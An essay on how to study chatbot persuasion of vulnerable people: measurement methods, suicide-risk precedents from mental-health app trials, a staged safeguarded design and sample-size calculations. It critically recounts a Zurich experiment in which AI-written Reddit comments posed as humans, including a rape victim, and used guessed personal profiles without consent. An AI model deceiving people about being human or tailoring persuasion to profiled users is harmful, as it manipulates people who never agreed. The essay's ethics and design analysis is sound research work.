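A change that users don't choose would make a better test. Moore, Anthis and colleagues note that Character.AI has announced an end to open-ended role-play for under-18s. Researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over it, before and after the change, since nobody chooses their date of birth. This would estimate the effect of losing access on 17-year-olds who gave their real age, but would reveal little about 13-year-olds.

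### What each method can establish

The table includes two methods from earlier studies: having children read a chatbot's conversation with someone else, and surveying Character.AI users or people with suicidal thoughts.

| Method | What the AI does | What happens to the person | What is missing for an estimate of susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional accounts | How the real product treats a stated age or crisis | Nothing | A real person |
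| Simulated users | Which chatbots and situations are worse, but not reliable rates | Nothing that can be checked | A real person |
| Reading transcripts | Nothing new, since researchers write the replies | Trust and liking | An attempt to persuade, and opinions before and after |
| Surveys | What users remember | What users report about themselves | A control group |
| Company chat logs | How often bad replies occur in ordinary use | Harm that users reveal in the chat | Beliefs beforehand, and a control group |
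| Donated chat logs | How long, severe cases unfold | A detailed history of people who came forward | People who stayed well |
| Before-and-after comparison | Nothing | Changes in distress, if the matching assumption holds | Random assignment, and a measure of persuasion |

These methods have different gaps, so they are more useful together. Researchers could record how chatbots talk to simulated depressed users and to simulated healthy ones, and use real logs to check that the difference isn't an artefact of the simulation. They could then have consenting adults from a panel discuss a harmless topic with a chatbot that uses one style or the other. If the style used with healthy people moved these adults by 4 points and the style used with depressed people moved them by 6, researchers could expect a depressed person of average susceptibility to move by about 6 points on that topic.

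That would settle how the chatbot's behavior differs, but not how people's responses differ. If depressed people could be between half and three times as susceptible as the panel, the effect on them would be between 3 and 18 points. Chat logs could give a minimum number of people who visibly come to harm, and a good before-and-after comparison could provide evidence for or against very large average effects on distress. Neither would show where in the 3-to-18-point range the persuasive effect lies.

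## Should vulnerable people be included, and how could it be done safely?

Researchers should include some vulnerable people in AI persuasion experiments, starting with people who can decide for themselves and topics where changing their minds would do no harm. The case for including people in an acute crisis is much weaker, and there is no case for trying to persuade a vulnerable person to do something dangerous. Trials of mental-health apps are the closest precedent, though their results only partly apply.

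### Arguments for and against inclusion

A woman with depression who joins a trial of a new treatment may recover because of it. If she joins a study in which a chatbot argues about bus fares, she gets only a few pounds. She bears any risk, while future users, regulators and companies benefit. The results could even help those who want to exploit people like her, since fraudsters as well as regulators could use a finding that flattery persuades lonely pensioners.

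The objection that vulnerable people would take on risk without direct benefit applies to ordinary participants too, so it depends on vulnerable people having more to lose. But many of them already talk to chatbots at home, with no ethics board or debriefing, and a supervised 15-minute conversation about bus fares would add very little risk. However, the fact that a teenager already gets bad advice from an app doesn't justify researchers giving them more.

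Excluding vulnerable people also shifts risk from the study to the product. If a company tests a chatbot only on healthy adults and then releases it to everyone, any harm to the untested groups will be found only after it has happened. That is a good reason to include them, provided that someone would act on the results. If no company or regulator would change anything after learning that a chatbot is twice as persuasive to 14-year-olds as to adults, the study has too little benefit to justify even a small risk. An ethics board could reasonably ask who would use the findings.

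A separate objection is that deceit can wrong participants without harming them, as PREPARED, a research-ethics project, points out in its comments on the draft of the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki. Suppose a widower spends an hour confiding in "Margaret" and then learns that a laboratory invented her. He may feel fine a week later, but the researchers have still used his trust for their own ends. Because researchers can tell him the truth instead, this is a strong argument against deceiving him but only a weak one for excluding him. PREPARED also worries about the opposite of exclusion, in which one research team after another goes to people in difficult circumstances to extract information.

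Debriefing may also fail in people who have memory loss or who trust the chatbot more than the researchers. This is probably the best reason to exclude vulnerable people from studies that use false or harmful claims. It is a weak reason when the topic is bus fares, because a failed debriefing would only leave participants with a slightly different opinion about buses.

A rule that bars every adult with depression because a few cannot decide for themselves also treats the rest as incapable and denies them the choice to take part. Blanket exclusion doesn't reliably protect people either, since panels already include many people whose illness nobody has asked about.

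### What mental-health trials did about suicide risk

Researchers who test mental-health apps have faced this choice for years and have mostly excluded vulnerable people. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which 60% to 90% of digital trials for depression and anxiety excluded people based on suicide risk. In one of those reviews, 70% of trials excluded people for recent suicidal thoughts and nearly 15% for a suicidal history, such as a past attempt.

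Some trials also remove people who become suicidal after joining. *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, the plan for a trial of a Canadian mental-health website, excludes people at risk of suicide and withdraws anyone who reports suicidal thoughts at a later check. Withdrawing these people can make a product look safer than it is, because those who got worse are missing from the later results.

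Excluding vulnerable people can also become a substitute for measuring harm. In *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Taher, Hsu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 23 studies and found that the main way they reduced risk was by excluding high-risk groups. Eight studies collected no safety data.

Researchers trying to help suicidal people can't exclude them so easily. *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research* (Bailey, Mühlmann and colleagues, 2020) found 18 studies of online programmes for people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and only three excluded anyone because their risk was too severe. One Australian trial enrolled 50 school pupils, average age 14.7, who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. They worked through the programme with a member of the school's wellbeing staff present and answered a weekly question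 about suicidal thoughts.

Half of the 15 researchers who answered Bailey and colleagues' survey had trouble getting ethics approval, but none had seen an adverse event that they attributed to their programme. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small and researchers may be slow to blame their own work.

#### The body dysmorphic disorder trial

Jaroszewski and colleagues report on a trial that admitted people with a history of suicidal thoughts and then monitored them. The trial gave 80 American adults with body dysmorphic disorder a smartphone app that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for 12 weeks, some of them after a three-month wait. People with this disorder are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice, and they have high rates of suicidal thoughts and attempts.

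The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts in the past month, very severe depression, or a history of bipolar or psychotic disorder. They accepted people with earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts. About 40% of participants had actively thought of suicide at some point in their lives, and 10% had attempted it.

Participants answered one question a week about death and suicide, scored from 0 to 3. Any score above 0 displayed emergency contacts. A score of 2 or 3 alerted a clinician, who had to phone the participant within 24 hours. Eleven people triggered 12 alerts, ten of which were about thoughts of death or suicide. Clinicians reached all but one person within hours and judged everyone they reached to be at low risk of attempting suicide in the near future. They withdrew the person they couldn't reach, whose symptoms had worsened.

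| Most serious answer during the trial | People (of 80) |
|---|---|
| No such thoughts reported | 46 |
| Life feels empty, or may not be worth living | 24 |
| Thoughts of death or suicide several times in a week | 10 |
| Daily thoughts, a specific plan or an attempt | 0 |

The often-quoted figure that 42.5% of participants thought about death or suicide combines the second and third rows, and most of those 34 people never gave the more serious answer. A quarter of all participants gave a worse answer at some point than in the week before the trial. This compares the worst of many weeks with a single week, so some increase was likely even if the app had no effect.

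The absence of attempts is encouraging but is limited evidence of safety. With no attempts among 80 participants, the true rate could still be as high as nearly 4% (3 ÷ 80, a rule of thumb for zero events). Only eight participants had attempted suicide before. If each had a 30% chance of another attempt during the trial, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none. More than a quarter of the weekly answers were also missing, and people may skip the question in their worst weeks.

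#### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

A persuasion study that screens for suicidal thoughts has to ask about them, and many ethics boards fear that asking is dangerous. In a 2015 survey cited in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of responding ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might worsen participants' risk.

The evidence is mostly against the worry that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly after people answered questions about suicide or saw material on it. The fall was 0.13 standard deviations overall and nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. This doesn't show that the questions helped, because people who join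 a study at a bad moment tend to feel better later anyway.

Comparisons with people who were not asked avoid that problem. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight such studies and found that asking had no significant effect on distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts and behaviour, though they say more high-quality trials are needed to settle the question.

Younger children seem to tolerate the questions too. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study of 192 children, with an average age of 10, who answered questions about suicidal thoughts every week or every month for a year. Children who answered more often did not report significantly more suicidal thoughts. However, every child was asked, so there was no unasked group for comparison. Among children with no history of suicidal thoughts, the odds of reporting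 them rose slightly over the year, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

Even when the average effect is zero, a few people may react badly. In interviews for *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some participants said that repeated questions put their suicidal thoughts into perspective, but others said the thoughts became more frequent or intense. Most pupils in a school survey cited in *What do young adolescents think about taking part in longitudinal self-harm research?* enjoyed taking part, but those who had thought about or experienced self-harm were more likely to find it upsetting. Researchers can still ask about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, as long as someone is available to respond to the answers.

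#### How much of this applies to persuasion?

These results support measuring vulnerability in a persuasion study. They say much less about the persuasion. A question about suicide doesn't recommend it, and the body dysmorphic disorder app was trying to make its users better. A chatbot that argued that life is pointless would have more in common with exposure to other people's suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which earlier research has linked to people's own, especially among the young, according to National Elf Service's *Can You ‘Catch’ Suicide?*

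Monitoring methods also need to change. A phone call within 24 hours suits a weekly question, but a persuasive conversation can be over in 15 minutes. And a weekly question about mood would miss a man who feels cheerful but has stopped taking his medication because a chatbot told him he no longer needs it.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a persuasion experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, between November 2024 and March 2025 without screening anyone or asking for consent. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a symbol called a delta to the comment that persuaded them. The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that they used accounts that appeared to belong to people to post AI-written comments on 1,061 posts.

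The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of comment. The first used only the post. The second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

| Type of comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
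| AI, using the poster's guessed characteristics | 18% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human comments | 3% |

The comparison with human commenters was not randomized, and it favors the AI. The system drafted 16 replies to each post and published only the one that another model ranked highest, whereas the human figure includes hasty comments. Comparing the first two rows is fairer and shows no clear gain from profiling people, which was one of the most intrusive parts of the study.

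#### Who was in the sample?

The draft paper describes only one filter, which removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It did not screen out suicidal people or children, although Reddit accepts users as young as 13. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the instructions for the profiling model, in which the youngest age option was 18 to 24. The model could therefore classify a 15-year-old only as an adult or as "unknown". The instructions also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

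The researchers left out posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. Posts disappear for many reasons, but people who were upset by a reply or regretted revealing something had a reason to delete theirs, so the results may omit some of the worst reactions.

Vulnerable people very probably took part, and the study exposed them to risk without producing any knowledge about them. It did not record participants' mood, isolation or true age.

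#### Consent and review

Some of the AI accounts used invented histories of trauma. The forum's moderators reported in *META* that one account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. But whether a comment is harmful depends partly on who reads it, and the researchers knew almost nothing about the readers.

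In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out what she would have checked before allowing a study without consent:

- The risk is no greater than that of daily life.
- No other scientific method can answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
- Participants learn about the study as soon as possible and can withdraw their data.

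Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. The researchers did not ask, and the moderators say they would have refused. Hurst thinks the trauma stories probably disqualified the study from being classed as low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen them.

The study went through ethics review, but that didn't prevent any of this. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. That advice was not binding. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

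The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first defended the project's insights and called its risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), considered the project one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The risks may well have been minimal for most posters, but the researchers collected no evidence of that. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that they later apologised and said they would not publish the results.

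The Zurich team had one good scientific point, which is that people on paid panels know they are being studied and may behave differently as a result. A safer study has to give up some of the realism the team wanted.

### A staged design

In *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone (2024) accept restricted samples in early tests of a treatment, but want samples that reflect its real users before a wide rollout. By that sensible standard, persuasion research is overdue for wider samples, because tens of thousands of panel members have completed the early tests and companies have released chatbots to more than a billion people.

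Researchers could widen their samples in four stages:

1. Adults on ordinary panels answer short questionnaires about loneliness, mood and memory, then discuss something harmless with a chatbot, such as whether museums should open late.
2. Researchers recruit 16- and 17-year-olds, then younger teenagers, along with adults who have mild cognitive impairment or are in treatment for depression. All of them discuss the same harmless topics.
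3. The same groups discuss subjects that matter to them, and the chatbot argues only for true or protective beliefs. It might tell older people that a real tax office never asks for payment in gift cards.
4. People who have recently been in crisis, or who lack capacity to consent, take part in a clinic or care home with staff beside them.

Each stage would begin only if the previous one caused no serious harm and its debriefing worked. The fourth stage may never be justified for some groups. If a company has already added safeguards because of results from people with mild and moderate depression, a study of people just out of hospital may contribute little.

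Every safeguard makes the study less like ordinary chatbot use.

| Safeguard | In practice | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topics | Museum hours, school start times | People may respond differently when their health or family is at stake |
| True or protective beliefs only | Warnings about scams, facts about treatment | A true claim may be easier to argue for than a false one |
| No deception | Everyone knows that the chatbot may try to persuade them | A real manipulator gives no warning |
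| Capacity check | Participants explain the study in their own words | The most impaired people don't get in |
| Assent and permission | Child and parent both agree | Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents stay away |
| Live monitoring | A trained person reads along and can end the chat | People may confide less, and nobody takes part at four in the morning |
| Stopping rules | Staff end a chat or pause the study at set limits | The strongest reactions may end before the final rating |
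| Tested debriefing | Researchers check that the correction worked | Nobody learns how long the uncorrected effect would have lasted |
| Follow-up | Calls after a day, a week and a month | The calls give isolated people company that they normally lack |

Many of these drawbacks matter less if the aim is to compare groups. Suppose healthy adults and teenagers go through the same safeguarded study, and the adults move 4 points while the teenagers move 6. The teenagers were more susceptible under those conditions, even if both groups would have moved more at home. Researchers could also put a second group of adults through an ordinary panel study. If those adults moved 6 points, the safeguards would have cut the adult effect by a third. If they cut the teenage effect by the same proportion, it would be 9 points without safeguards. But the proportion might differ, since being watched might inhibit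 teenagers more than adults.

#### Arguing only for the truth

Persuading participants towards true beliefs can benefit them directly, which most persuasion studies do not. A widow who learns to recognise a scam, for example, is better off for having taken part. Researchers could give the control group the same information at the end, so that they benefit too.

Trying to persuade vulnerable people can still backfire. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive or gullible, and resistance was prominent among those most committed to a theory. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to assess whether such conversations can strengthen the beliefs of people who resist.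 A depressed man who believes that no treatment works might leave an argument with a chatbot more certain of it. Researchers should therefore report how many participants' beliefs moved in the wrong direction, as well as the average change.

The beliefs a chatbot promotes also have to be true for the person using it. "Exercise improves mood" is a reasonable thing to tell most people but could harm someone with an eating disorder. A clinician should approve the claims for each group, and the researchers should check that the model keeps to them.

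#### Honest consent without giving everything away

Researchers can keep participants from knowing which group they are in without deceiving them. They could say: "You will talk to an AI system. It may try to change your mind about something, or it may just chat. We will tell you which at the end." Participants then consent to not knowing their group until the end.

The warning may put people on their guard. Researchers can measure this effect in healthy adults by giving half of them the warning and the other half a vaguer description approved by an ethics board. If the AI persuades both groups about equally, the honest warning has little effect on the results. But researchers can't safely assume that the warning works equally well on people who forget it during the conversation.

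#### When to stop

A participant should be able to end the chat with one click and still receive full payment. If the participant mentions self-harm or becomes distressed, the person monitoring the chat should end it and phone them immediately. Bailey and colleagues note that strict monitoring has a drawback in suicide research, because the people most likely to use an online programme may be those who value its anonymity.

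The study as a whole also needs a limit on harm, set in advance and applied by people who have no stake in the results. Suppose they pause the study if three of the first 100 participants become distressed enough to need a clinician. This rule has about an 8% chance of pausing the study needlessly if the true rate of such distress is 1%, and about an 88% chance of pausing it if the true rate is 5%. Lowering the limit to two people raises those chances to about 26% and 96%. The extra needless pauses may be acceptable when the participants are 14 years old.

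#### Testing the debriefing first

Researchers could test the debriefing on healthy adults before any vulnerable person takes part. Costello and colleagues asked participants for a third rating after debriefing them, and a fourth a week later would show whether the correction lasts. If ratings rise from 50 to 58 after the persuasion attempt and fall only to 55 after the debriefing, the debriefing has removed 3 of the 8 points and needs more work.

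Researchers would then have to repeat the test in each new group. For a person with memory problems, the debriefing might include a printed sheet and, if the participant agrees, a conversation with a relative. When the chatbot has argued only for something true, researchers have no false belief to correct, so they can follow its effect for months. They couldn't ethically leave participants believing a false claim for that long.

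However, follow-up doesn't reach everyone. In *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, a trial of a self-help app, between 34% and 43% of participants were missing from the follow-up surveys. Researchers who can't reach someone after a persuasion study should not assume that the person is well.

### How many people would it take?

A comparison of teenagers with adults needs four groups, because teenagers and adults each need their own control group. Suppose that final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points between the effect on teenagers and the effect on adults. With four groups of equal size and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number needed in each is

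**4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 4² = 1,225**

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The first 4 is there because the comparison combines the random error of four averages, and the last number is the difference to be detected. Four groups of 1,225 make 4,900 people, half of them teenagers. If three in ten families agreed, the researchers would have to approach about 8,200 families to recruit the 2,450 teenagers.

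Detecting a 4-point effect in teenagers alone would take 1,225 people in total. Showing that the effect is 4 points larger in teenagers than in adults would take four times as many, so a study can easily be large enough to show that a chatbot persuades teenagers but far too small to show that they are more susceptible than adults.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need in two ways. They can adjust for people's opening ratings, which predict much of the variation in their final ones. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, the standard deviation left to explain falls from 25 points to 15, and the total number of participants falls to about 1,800. Researchers can also reuse a very large adult study. If they already know the adult effect almost exactly, they need about 1,225 teenagers instead of 2,450, even without using the opening ratings. This works only if the teenagers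 talk to the same model about the same topic as the adults did, and companies often withdraw old models.

Studies in the fourth stage would be much smaller. With 200 people who had recently been in crisis, half of them in the control group, and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the persuasive effect would be about 7 points. A study of that size could rule out a very large effect but could not distinguish a typical effect from no effect.

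Researchers need more participants to detect rarer harms. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 1,000 people, the chance that *n* people all escape harm is 0.999ⁿ. Researchers would therefore have to expose about 3,000 people to the persuasive chatbot to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The study of 4,900 people would expose only 1,225 teenagers, leaving a 29% chance of seeing no cases among them.

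One case of serious harm would also not show that the chatbot caused it. If 1 in 1,000 people would come to serious harm without the chatbot, and the chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with proper stopping rules would probably end long before enough people had been harmed to establish the chatbot's effect.
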